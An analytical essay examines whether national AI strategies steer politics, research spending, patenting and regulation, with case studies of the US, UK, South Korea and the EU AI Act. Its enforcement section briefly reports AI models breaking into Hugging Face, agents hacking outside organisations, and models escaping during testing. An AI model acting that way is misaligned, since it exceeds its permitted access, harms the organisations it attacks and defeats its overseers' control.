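Antoine and Chalmers scored the United States on the July 2025 Action Plan. They note that the March 2026 legislative recommendations would have put the country elsewhere on their map, but they do not say in which cluster.

The Action Plan has 30 policy headings. Nearly all of them concern innovation, infrastructure or foreign rivals, and none mentions children. The 2026 document has 27 main recommendations, of which seven are about protecting children and only three come under the heading for innovation and American dominance. The same president approved both documents within eight months, and his officials had not changed their minds about the AI race, yet a program that scores themes would find much more regulation and much less growth in the newer one.

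The documents differ because they serve different purposes. According to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, the plan and later orders laid out high-level strategy, while the recommendations propose particular laws for Congress to pass. Congress might plausibly agree on children's safety, and a White House that wants legislators to override state AI laws has to offer them something in return. The plan was mainly a list of tasks for federal agencies, which don't need that kind of persuasion.

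The Action Plan is the better choice for comparing national strategies because it is broader and the government's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presented it as American strategy in October 2026. But using one document per country hides how much a government's documents can vary. Scoring Biden's 2023 order instead might well place the United States beside France and Germany. A careful study would score several documents from each government and report the spread. If the spread within the United States were as wide as the distance between clusters, the clusters would reflect the type of document more than the country.

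### What survives a change of government

A vision that belongs to a nation should outlast the politicians who announced it. The ambition to lead in AI has survived every American election since 2016, but Faveri and Bhasin found that most other governments share it. A fair test therefore has to look at what is distinctive in each country's vision.

The United States dropped protections for citizens first. In the White House text of a December 2025 order that called on his advisers to draft a national framework, Trump wrote that he had revoked Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry". Biden's officials had worried about discrimination by algorithms, such as a landlord's software that turns away Black tenants. That concern disappeared from federal strategy along with Biden's AI order, and Trump's officials replaced it with a concern about ideological bias in the models themselves, such as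 a chatbot with progressive opinions.

Several less visible measures survived. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which Congress passed at the end of Trump's first term, is still law. The Action Plan keeps a programme, begun as a pilot under Biden, that gives academics access to computing power. It also keeps the 2023 risk guidelines, with instructions to remove the passages on misinformation, diversity and climate. Legal form explains much of this pattern, because a president can quickly cancel an executive order but only Congress can repeal a statute. The survival of the 2020 act is therefore weak evidence that Americans share the vision behind it.

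The belief that private companies should build AI is a better candidate for a lasting American vision. Obama, Biden and Trump all held it, and by 1993 American officials already thought that private companies should build the information superhighway. In August 2025 Trump's government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, which is hard to reconcile with that belief, but it hasn't tried to build its own models to compete with those of the leading companies. Material interest is again a serious rival explanation, because the United States has the world's richest technology companies and even a president with no vision would probably leave the work to them.

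American oversight of AI shows how far circumstances can push a government to act against its stated vision. Trump's officials came to office determined to remove Biden's rules, and in September 2026 the vice president was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By then the government was reviewing the most capable models before release, though only with the companies' consent. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes rival camps within the administration. The treasury secretary and the chief of staff had quietly encouraged some oversight, while David Sacks and a senior Pentagon official distrusted it. A task force has 120 days to reconcile them. Its co-chair told Curi that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win. The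 vision of a race seems to have kept the administration united but not settled what to do about dangerous models, since each camp can present its own policy as the way to win.

Britain's vision of AI hardly changed when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in 2024. In their 2021 strategy, the Conservatives aimed to make the country a "global AI superpower". In its January 2025 action plan, Labour promised to make it an "AI maker, not an AI taker", although the new government cancelled and later revived a supercomputer that the Conservatives had promised to Edinburgh. Labour put more stress on public services, but its passages on growth might be hard to tell from the Conservatives'.

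South Korea is the strongest case for a durable national vision. Under Moon Jae-in, the government's 2019 strategy aimed to make the country third in the world in digital competitiveness by 2030. Yoon Suk Yeol, from the opposing party, promised in 2024 to make it one of the top three AI powers. Lee Jae Myung, elected after Yoon was removed from office, adopted the same goal and added a promise of AI for everyone. The three presidents disagreed bitterly about much else, including nuclear reactors, so their agreement on AI was not automatic. That agreement also fits the older vision of national development through technology that Jasanoff and Kim described in 2009. But Samsung and SK hynix sell memory chips to AI companies worldwide, and a president of either party would have wanted that business to grow.

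China, India and the Emirates can't provide this test because the Communist Party, Narendra Modi and the ruling families were in power before their countries' first AI strategies and still are. The three countries' visions have been steady, as one would expect without a change of government.

The European Union's vision of AI changed without a change of leader. Ursula von der Leyen became president of the Commission in December 2019 and presented its plans for an "ecosystem of trust" a few weeks later. She was still president in 2025, when the Commission turned towards gigafactories and simpler rules. Between those dates, ChatGPT was released, Mario Draghi published a report on Europe's weak competitiveness, and Trump returned to office. Because the vision changed this much in five years under the same leader, events and rivals probably shaped it more than a settled European idea of the good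 society did. The part of the earlier vision that the EU had written into law lasted, although in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of that too.

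## Do AI strategies move research money and research?

An AI strategy changes research only if officials budget for its promises, agencies spend the money, and researchers do work they would not otherwise have done. Each step can fail separately. Evidence on the first two steps comes mainly from auditors and spending trackers, and on the third mainly from patents.

### From words to budgets

Most strategies are hard to check against a budget. Most describe aspirations without a plan for carrying them out or tracking progress, according to *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025). In the EU, only Finland, France and Hungary set indicators for judging results. Canada published its strategy in 2017 but no progress report until 2023. Detailed indicators do not guarantee action. Argentina's 2019 plan had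 79 actions and more than 70 indicators, but the government that wrote it was about to leave office, and its successor did not adopt it.

In December 2022 three Stanford researchers, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, checked how far the American government had carried out two presidential orders about AI and a 2020 law on AI in government. Using public records, they could confirm compliance with fewer than 40 percent of the requirements, though some agencies may have complied without publishing anything. Most of the requirements were for plans, inventories and guidance, so the results are better evidence about administrative follow-through than about money.

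American science funding can fall far short of what was promised. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which its supporters presented partly as an answer to China, authorised $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2024. An authorisation only permits spending, and the money comes from a separate appropriation. For 2024 Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion, or 58% of the authorised amount. The NSF then awarded roughly $1.9 billion in AI grants, according to figures from Stanford HAI.

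The act covered all of the NSF's work, so the shortfall was not specific to AI. The NSF's appropriation fell by about 8 percent between 2023 and 2024, while AI grants from all federal agencies rose by about a quarter, from $4.0 billion to $5.1 billion. This shift towards AI could have come from the national vision, or from thousands of researchers who found AI exciting and wrote proposals about it.

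Lee Jae Myung's government proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, about three times the previous year's 3.3 trillion, but kept Yoon Suk Yeol's goal of making South Korea one of the top three AI powers. If the same goal is compatible with either budget, it can't explain the increase. More likely explanations are the release of ever more capable models, strong demand for Korean memory chips and a new president's wish for faster growth. Lee may have taken the goal more seriously than Yoon did, but that would be hard to establish from anything except the budget itself.

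The largest sum announced for AI in France was €109 billion, which the government presented at a summit in February 2025. Most of it was to come from private and foreign investment in data centres. A report from the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, counts three phases of the national AI strategy and puts its cost at €2.4 billion. Treating the €109 billion as a budget would therefore greatly overestimate what the strategy committed the state to do. Valentin, a member of the lower house, set the €109 billion against the findings of the national audit office in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the minister for AI.

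### From budgets to spending

Late legislation can hold up AI funding even when a government still supports the vision behind it. The European Commission planned to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI between 2021 and 2027 through Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and a smaller programme for digital technology. Horizon Europe was due to start in January 2021, but lawmakers didn't adopt it until that spring. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, found that the delay left spending on AI €600 million short, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). That is about seven months of spending at the planned rate.

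Pingen (2024), in *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*, explains that the auditors' report covered the Commission's AI plans of 2018 and 2021 and their results up to 2023. The auditors found that the Commission had increased its spending on AI research but had not significantly raised private co-funding, Eunews reports. The second finding matters more because the larger goal was for Europe as a whole to invest €20 billion a year by the end of the decade. The EU budget would provide about €1 billion of that, so national governments and companies would have to supply the other €19 billion.

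heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* adds that the auditors considered the investment targets vague and outdated. Some arithmetic supports them. EU programmes allocated €8 billion to AI between 2014 and 2020, or about €1.1 billion a year, and one estimate puts this at roughly 7 percent of all AI investment in Europe. The total would then already have been about €16 billion a year. A target of €20 billion by 2030 therefore asked for growth of only a quarter in a decade when investment elsewhere multiplied, and Europe could meet it while falling further behind. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, agreed that research projects needed measurable targets, but warned against indicators that would burden the people running them.

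France's audit office, the Cour des comptes, gives a more favourable account of research in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). It concludes that the strategy's second phase strengthened centres of excellence and that France's place in AI research and higher education keeps improving, though with several limits. The auditors were well placed to judge whether the state had set up what it promised, but judging whether French research would have improved anyway requires a comparison with countries that had no such strategy.

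The American figures are detailed enough to compare with the dates of strategies. Stanford HAI adds up federal grants and contracts for AI, counting only the money that agencies commit after AI first appears in an award. The total stayed between about $0.12 billion and $0.14 billion a year from 2014 to 2016, then almost doubled in 2017, the year after Barack Obama's White House published its AI strategy documents. That rise fits the idea that the strategy moved money, but growth slowed from about 80 percent in 2018 to 65 percent in 2019, when Donald Trump signed his order on American leadership in AI, and to about 50 percent in 2020. Growth jumped again in 2021, after Congress had put a national AI initiative into law, and annual spending reached $5.9 billion by 2024.

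These dates can't show whether the strategies moved the money, because machine learning was becoming far more useful in the same years. Researchers' use of the term "AI" also changed. A medical researcher who used statistics to read X-rays in 2014 might have called the same work AI in 2020, and the tracker would have counted it as new AI spending. Spending estimates still depend heavily on the definition of AI. The NSF has put its AI investment at more than $700 million a year, well under half of what Stanford HAI's figures imply for 2024.

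American strategies from 2019 onwards stressed dominance over rivals, but the growth in publicly recorded AI spending followed the interests of medical researchers and their funders more closely. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services awarded about $2.1 billion in AI grants, roughly three times what the Defense Department spent on AI grants and contracts together. The health department had overtaken the NSF as the largest source of AI grants after a steep rise that began in 2020. Public records leave out classified military work, so the true gap between health and military spending is smaller and may not exist.

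European data are weaker. Stanford HAI finds that European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion in Britain, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. These figures leave out research grants and often record the maximum value of a contract instead of the sum paid. The Sénat reports €2.4 billion for France, far more than the $320 million in contracts, which suggests that contract data miss most of what a strategy costs.

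### Public money beside private money

American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025. That is 14 times the $20.4 billion that the federal government spent on AI grants and contracts in the twelve years to 2024, and almost 50 times what it spent in 2024. The comparison somewhat overstates the private lead in research funding, because much of the private money pays for computers and products, while most of the public money pays for research. The public total also leaves out tax breaks and subsidies for chip factories. Neither difference is nearly large enough to close the gap. An American strategy that doubled federal AI spending would have added about 2 percent to the combined public and private total.

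A small public budget can still change which questions researchers study. *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* (Kerry and Mishra, 2026) reports that about 42 percent of private AI investment worldwide between 2014 and 2025 went to infrastructure, models, research and governance, 6.5 percent to medicine and 0.03 percent to environmental technology. By contrast, the American health department supplied about 42 percent of federal AI grants in 2024. Public funders evidently favour different subjects from private investors, so a strategy is more likely to affect neglected fields than the total volume of research.

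Kerry and Mishra also offer a rival explanation for differences between countries. AI investment tends to follow what a country already does well, such as robotics and manufacturing in Japan or industrial automation in Germany. If Japan's strategy promises robots and Japanese researchers then build them, the existing robotics industry could explain both the promise and the research.

### What happened to inventors after the first AI policy

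The fullest study of the third link is *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues. They used about 1.57 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019 to study what happened to individual inventors in 42 countries after their governments adopted a first national AI policy.

They first had to decide which patents and policies concerned AI. For the patents, they trained a program on applications that the US patent office had already classified, so that it could recognise similar ones elsewhere. For the policies, they took more than 1,000 entries from an OECD database, asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was a national AI policy, and kept those that got a yes at least seven times. Research assistants then looked up the budgets.

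The economists also examined whether inventors took more risks. They called a patent novel if no other patent filed in the same year had closely similar text. By this measure, about a quarter of AI patents were novel. Novel patents were more likely than others to be among the most cited, and roughly twice as likely to reach the top 0.1 percent. Their citation counts also varied far more, which supports treating them as risky.

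Liu and colleagues then used a stacked form of difference-in-differences, which compares changes in places with and without a policy. Each country that adopted a policy gets its own comparison group of countries that had not yet adopted one or never did. A simpler version would instead compare later adopters with early ones, whose inventors were still responding to their own country's policy. The economists followed the same inventors over time, so fixed differences in talent or national culture could not produce the result.

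After a first policy, the share of novel patents rose 2.8 percentage points and their number rose 3.4 percent, relative to the comparison countries. Total AI patents per inventor fell about 9 percent. The citation-weighted count, in which each patent counts as one plus the number of later patents that cite it, fell 37.5 percent. The citation estimates are much less precise than those for novelty and patent numbers.

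To combine these results, suppose a group of inventors would have filed 100 AI patents without the policy, 25 of them novel. With the policy, they file about 91, 26 of them novel. Nearly all of the change comes from ordinary patents, which drop from 75 to 65.

These falls are relative to the comparison countries. Average filings per inventor rose over time in both groups, but they rose less in the countries with a policy.

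Liu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a J-curve, in which output dips while people explore and later rises above where it started. They argue that governments paid for risky projects that companies would have avoided, so more projects failed at first. As evidence, they report that patents in the top 1 percent by citations had recovered to above the comparison level by the eighth year, although total patent counts were still below it.

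The recovery is weak evidence because very few countries could contribute to it. The data end in 2019, so only countries whose first policy dates from 2011 or earlier have data for an eighth year. Of the 25 countries the economists also analysed individually, only the United States had a policy that early. American companies and universities were leaders in deep learning by 2019, and their most cited patents might have pulled ahead without any federal policy.

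Exploration also doesn't explain the fall in citations well. Liu and colleagues find that novel patents get slightly more citations on average than other patents, even counting the failures. A shift towards them should therefore raise average citations a little, yet average citations fell by 30 percent. A change in fewer than three patents out of every hundred could hardly produce such a drop, so something else was lowering citations in these countries.

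American patents give more direct evidence about public money, since inventors must declare government funding in them. Government-funded patents were 17.6 percentage points more likely to be novel than other patents, which supports the claim that the government backs unusual research. But they were only about half as likely to be among the 1 percent most cited. Public funders seem to have chosen novel projects with respectable prospects more often than projects that might succeed spectacularly.

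### How the results hold up

Liu and colleagues checked their results in several ways, and the table compares their main estimates with three of the checks.

| Outcome per inventor | Main estimate | Allowing for national income | Alternative estimator | Same test on non-AI patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of novel patents | +2.8 points | +2.0 points | +1.0 point | No test |
| Number of patents | −9% | −6% | 0% | −9% |
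| Citation-weighted patents | −37.5% | −18% | −16% | −33% |

The last column is a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. AI policies ought to change AI patents much more than patents for, say, engines or medicines. But the estimated effects on non-AI patents are almost as large as those on AI patents, although Liu and colleagues describe them as much smaller. The non-AI estimates are less certain, so the true effects could be zero, but they could just as well be real. If they are real, inventors in these countries fell behind in most fields at once, and the AI policies may have had nothing to do with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a decline in AI could spread to other fields, since AI is useful in many of them. That might explain a small effect on non-AI patents, but not one nearly as large as the effect on AI patents.

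In another placebo test, the economists gave each country a random policy date. Only about 3 percent of these simulations produced a fall comparable to the real one, so the result is unlikely to be chance, though another cause could have coincided with the true dates. To check whether inventors had started keeping sensitive work secret, the economists also looked at AI patents with military uses and found no significant change.

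The alternative estimator, in the fourth column, is a respected method for policies that start in different years, but it has a weakness here because it requires converting patent counts into logarithms. Under this method, the fall in the number of patents disappears, but the smaller falls in citations remain. Leaving the United States or China out of the main analysis makes little difference. Novelty rises in every check, and this is the study's best-supported finding, although the size of the rise is uncertain.

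Although novelty rose overall, the country-by-country estimates show it rising in 11 countries and falling in 14. The main analysis gives every inventor equal weight, so countries with many inventors dominate it, and novelty clearly rose in two of them, Japan and the United States. The number of patents fell in 19 of the 25 countries. Argentina had the largest estimated rise in novelty, 18 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Liu and colleagues date Argentina's national AI plan to 2018, while Pelissari and colleagues date it to 2019, the last year in the data.

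### Policies are not visions

The study measures when a country introduced its first AI-related policy, but most of these policies contain little about what a good future society would look like. The first American policy in the data is the National Robotics Initiative of 2011, five years before the White House published an AI strategy. Japan's is a supercomputing project, Australia's is a medical research fund, and Norway's is a law on testing self-driving vehicles.

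The number of policies is also unclear. Liu and colleagues say in one place that they identified 120 AI policies and in another that their analysis includes 188. The two figures have different starting years, and they don't explain how the figures relate. The main results depend only on the date of each country's first policy, so this matters less, but it makes the selection harder to reproduce.

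The short period covered is a more serious limit. More than half of the 25 countries adopted their first policy in 2017 or 2018, so their data cover at most two full years after it. The data end before the release of ChatGPT, America's AI Action Plan and China's AI Plus policy. Patents are also an incomplete record of AI research, much of which appears as papers and free software, so a strategy that led universities to publish more and patent less would look like a failure by this measure.

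Liu and colleagues also estimated the effect of each type of policy, which comes closer to separating the effect of the vision from that of the money. "Governance" policies, which set a strategic direction and create bodies to oversee it, had no detectable effect. Financial support was followed by a rise of 2.4 percentage points in the share of novel patents, and infrastructure and training by a rise of 3.6 points, but both were also followed by fewer patents. Guidance and regulation were followed by declines in both novelty and patent numbers.

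There is fairly good evidence that financial support changes the number of patents and that governance policies alone do not, since the estimate for governance is close to zero and precise. For novelty, the evidence is inconclusive. The margin of error around the governance estimate runs from about −1.6 to +2.5 points, so the effect could be as large as that of financial support. Governments also tend to adopt several types of policy together, but the economists estimated each type separately. A country that published a strategy in March and funded it in June would appear in both groups.

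### What more money does by itself

*Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?* (Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou, 2025) looks only at the effect of money. It estimates that in European regions between 2003 and 2021, a 1 percent increase in public spending on research and development (R&D) raised AI patents per person by 0.27 percent. The researchers trained a program on about 2,000 patents they had sorted by hand, then used it to identify some 209,000 AI patents among nearly 1.4 million.

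Governments often give research money to regions that are already strong, or to struggling regions that need help, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the money with the reasons for giving it. Evgenidis and colleagues looked only at the part of public R&D that moved with national spending on defence research. Governments usually change that spending because of wars and threats, and seldom because a particular region has become good at AI. The researchers assumed that regions with more public-sector jobs in 2002 would be more exposed to these changes.

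The simple comparison gives a much smaller effect, 0.05 percent. When the researchers allow for each region's earlier AI patents, the estimate falls from 0.27 to about 0.2. It is statistically clear only for the years from 2015. Defence research may also yield more AI patents per euro than public research in general, because armies have long paid for image recognition and speech processing, which made up most of the AI patents in the training set.

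Taken at face value, the estimate suggests that more public R&D spending leads to more AI patents, but far less than proportionally. A region that produces 100 AI patents a year would gain about three from a 10 percent increase in spending. If the relationship also held for large increases, doubling the spending would add about 21.

This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that patents declined after governments offered financial support. The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. A region can gain patents because new inventors start work there, even if each existing inventor files fewer. But that doesn't fully explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues also found that total AI patents fell by about 23 percent in countries that adopted policies, relative to the comparison group. The choice of comparison group also matters. Until 2016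 it included China, where AI patents were growing very rapidly, and without China the fall per inventor shrinks from 9 to 7 percent. Given this and the placebo results, it seems safer to claim that public money increases AI patents than that AI policies reduce them.

### Separating the vision from the money

Researchers could separate the effect of a vision from that of money by sorting countries into four groups. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

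| | No new money | New money |
|---|---|---|
| No new vision | Research grows by 10% | Research grows by 20% |
| New vision | Research grows by 12% | Research grows by 25% |

In this example, the vision adds 2 percentage points without money and 5 points with it. The money is more effective when there is a vision, perhaps because the vision helps funders choose a common direction. A study that compared only countries with neither a vision nor money and countries with both would find a difference of 15 points and might attribute all of it to the strategy.

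Real countries don't fall into these groups at random. A government that publishes a vision and funds nothing may be poor, or may not mean what it says, and either would hold back research. A funding agency could avoid this problem by offering every university the same grants on the same terms, but sending each one of two invitations at random. One would describe the national vision, for example AI that helps old people live at home, and the other would just ask for good research on AI. If the universities that received the vision proposed many more care robots, the vision would have changed the research. However, the experiment would test only a short exposure to a text, not the effect of living for years in a country whose institutions repeat it.

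The European Union may already offer a way to test whether a new vision changes the research that gets funded. Its 2021 to 2027 budget fixed the total for research years before the Commission turned from trustworthy AI towards gigafactories and faster adoption in 2025. Researchers could compare how the subjects of AI grants changed over that period in the EU's programmes and in national agencies whose governments had kept the same vision. They would have to exclude money that the Commission moved between programmes and read the projects themselves, because applicants quickly adopt new vocabulary. If the subjects of EU grants shifted no more than those of national grants, the new vision would probably have changed the wording of European research more than its content.

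## Do AI strategies shape regulation?

The European Union offers the clearest case of a vision of AI that may have steered regulation. In 2019 an expert group chosen by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a binding law meant to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. In 2026 the EU postponed much of the law before those parts took effect. Researchers can therefore study both whether the vision led to the rules and whether it has protected them since.

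### From guidelines to statute

The guidelines came out in April 2019 and had no legal force. That July, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose legislation on AI within her first hundred days as Commission president. The Commission published only a discussion paper in that time and proposed a law in 2021. The member governments and the European Parliament amended it, and the EU published the final Act on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act*.

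The Act sorts AI systems by how risky their use is. The maker of a spam filter has no new duties, while the maker of a chatbot has to ensure that people are told they are talking to a machine. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its maker will have to check the training data for bias, keep records and design the system so that a recruiter can overrule it. A few uses, such as social scoring, are illegal.

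The table shows what became of the seven requirements in the guidelines.

| Requirement in 2019 | Treatment in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Privacy and data governance | Binding rules on training data, with privacy left to older law |
| Transparency | Binding, including labels for chatbots and deepfakes |
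| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Binding checks for bias, but public participation in design is voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary |
| Accountability | Records, complaints and fines, but no new right to compensation |

The experts had also raised specific concerns about four uses of AI. The EU's AI Act banned citizen scoring, restricted the tracking of people by face, and required disclosure for AI that passes for human. It excluded the fourth use, autonomous weapons, along with all other military AI.

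The experts defined "human-centric" in their glossary. Lawmakers used the phrase in the Act but left it out of its 68 definitions.

### General-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated specific uses of AI, so it suited a model that can write poems, software or legal advice poorly. Parliament and the member governments therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models. The French government had proposed duties for the makers of general-purpose systems in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people often credit for the chapter. ChatGPT more plausibly explains why the final duties went so far. All providers must document their models and respect copyright. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

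In November 2023 France changed sides and joined Germany and Italy in proposing that companies follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Mistral, a French AI company founded that April, had lobbied against strict rules for models. The duties stayed in the Act despite the three governments' proposal.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with comments from more than 1,000 participants, and model providers had separate workshops with the drafters. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused. A company that signs writes its own safety framework, decides what level of risk is acceptable, and releases a model only if its risk is within that level. The Commission's AI Office supervises the process.

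A company that follows the code is not legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament notes that only officially recognised technical standards can provide that presumption, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

### What the texts reveal about company influence

*How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) compares the guidelines, the Act and the code as expressions of the EU's sociotechnical imaginary. It codes passages on eight dimensions: the desired future, geopolitics, the justification for acting, who is responsible, whether AI is a problem or a solution, related policy issues, the risks, and what AI is supposed to do.

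They found that responsibility fell on fewer groups over time. The guidelines gave roles to developers, executives, regulators and citizens. The Act relies mainly on the companies that provide or use AI, and on individuals who are expected to become "AI literate". The code places nearly all responsibility on the companies that sign it. Its drafters mostly asked for documents, although the experts of 2019 had warned that an ethics code could never replace ethical reasoning. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that the EU shares responsibility for governing AI with large technology companies, which help produce the rules that apply to them. They call the language of human-centrism "political bullshit" because, in their view, it hides conflicts between those companies and everyone else.

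They overstate one omission when they write that the Act never acknowledges AI's direct material consequences, including its environmental impact. The Act's preamble repeats the guidelines' principle of environmental well-being, and providers of general-purpose models must record how much energy their models use, though these provisions are weak.

A larger difficulty is that a duty placed on a company is poor evidence that the company wanted it. Car makers, for example, run crash tests because regulators require them. A strict regulator and one controlled by the industry could both make AI companies test their own models. The three documents also have different purposes. An ethics document written by experts has room for public deliberation that a compliance manual does not, so some of the narrowing would probably have happened without lobbying.

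Oleart and Flores Moleón cite research showing that technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other industry, but spending doesn't show whether the lobbying worked. A dated request followed by a change in the draft would be better evidence. In 2022, for example, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and the final Act does not classify general-purpose models as high-risk. But officials may have reached the same view independently, since such a model has no single use to classify.

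Recent events give stronger support than the texts do to the claim that regulators depend on companies. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao (2026) reports in *EU AI oversight enters the phase of real enforcement* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Regulators who get such news from the company concerned depend on that company, whether or not it lobbied for the arrangement.

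The political scientist Onur Bakiner studied 302 responses to the draft Act. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), he found that respondents disagreed about what AI is and how it relates to society, whether law can or should guide technology, and how far lawmakers should intervene in scientific debates. Many also disagreed with the lawmakers. The Act therefore can't express a vision that all these groups shared. The responses could also help researchers measure influence, by listing what each group asked for and checking whether the final law moved towards it.

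Oldenburg and Papyshev say that critical AI scholars, who study present harms such as bias and surveillance, informed the Act. Oleart and Flores Moleón trace the Act to Silicon Valley. Both pairs can point to passages that support their account, so reading the Act can't settle who influenced it.

### The revision of 2026

The European Union's rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices a year later. Six days before the first date, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring to December 2027 and those for products to August 2028. Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

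The official reason for the delay is that the EU was not ready. The Commission had asked for technical standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both deadlines. They published the first one in October 2026. National governments were late too. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement.

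Missing standards can explain a postponement, but not all of the changes. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures that help them do so. Makers of machinery will mostly follow their own industry's safety law instead of the AI Act. The European Union justified these changes as ways to reduce burdens and overlap, which fits the Commission's newer vision of faster adoption. Lawmakers also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse, with effect from 2 December 2026.

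Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates, and Oleart and Flores Moleón think it doesn't challenge companies enough, but they all find more continuity than change.

The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal questions three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is also examining OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first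 enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, and campaigners urged it to proceed to evaluations and fines if necessary, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

Critics say a companion proposal on data protection would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The proposal was not yet law that autumn. Member governments agreed their position only on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

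### Legal tradition, trade pressure and elections

The European vision could have shaped the law, since the guidelines came before von der Leyen's promise to legislate. But the AI Act also follows an older European legal tradition. Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products by writing broad safety requirements into law and leaving the details to standards bodies. A toymaker who meets the standards can put a CE mark on the toy and sell it anywhere in the EU. The AI Act applies this method to software, which is why missing standards could delay it. The EU's data protection law of 2016 already gave people a right to human review of some automated decisions, so human oversight was not a new idea in 2019.

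Legal tradition therefore explains the Act's structure and several of its requirements, but not its ban on social scoring. Product-safety law gave the EU no reason to adopt the ban, which the experts had discussed in 2019. The ban is the most specific match between the vision and the law, but it required little of European companies because few were selling such systems. Neither legal tradition nor the vision explains why lawmakers left environmental well-being mostly voluntary, since the EU already limited the energy use of products from fridges to servers and the experts wanted environmental well-being included.

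Opposition from powerful companies is a harder test. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, but not those for general-purpose models. By then it had kept its rules for general-purpose models despite opposition from Mistral and three of its largest member states, which suggests a real commitment to regulating them. Its commitment to regulating high-risk systems did not hold once the rules became inconvenient.

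American trade pressure is a poor explanation for this result. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If that threat had determined the revision, the EU would probably have relaxed the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies. But it gave more relief to the employers, banks and machine builders that use AI in Europe. Their interests and the lack of standards explain the revision better.

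Elections are harder to rule out. In June 2024 voters elected a more right-wing European Parliament, and the Commission turned towards competitiveness soon afterwards, so researchers can't separate the effect of the new vision from that of the election. The first paragraph of the 2026 law's preamble still repeats the aim of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI". Since the same language accompanied both the adoption of the rules and their postponement, it can't explain the change.

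### Light rules in Washington, binding rules in the states

A vision of American leadership through free enterprise should produce light regulation. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order was a partial exception, because it required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

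This is close to an ideal test, in which only the vision changes. The companies, the technology and the statutes were the same as the week before. Trump did bring new advisers and donors from the technology industry, so material interest remains a possible explanation. But the speed of the change suggests that the vision of a president, or of the people around the president, can steer any policy the president can change with a signature.

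Congress passed no general AI safety law under either president. The free-enterprise vision could explain this, but so could ordinary deadlock. Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, although many members of both parties say they want one.

Meanwhile, several states wrote binding rules. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill that year, then in September 2025 signed a milder one that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California acted even though most of the companies that would benefit from light rules are based there. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025. Republican-governed Texas banned AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

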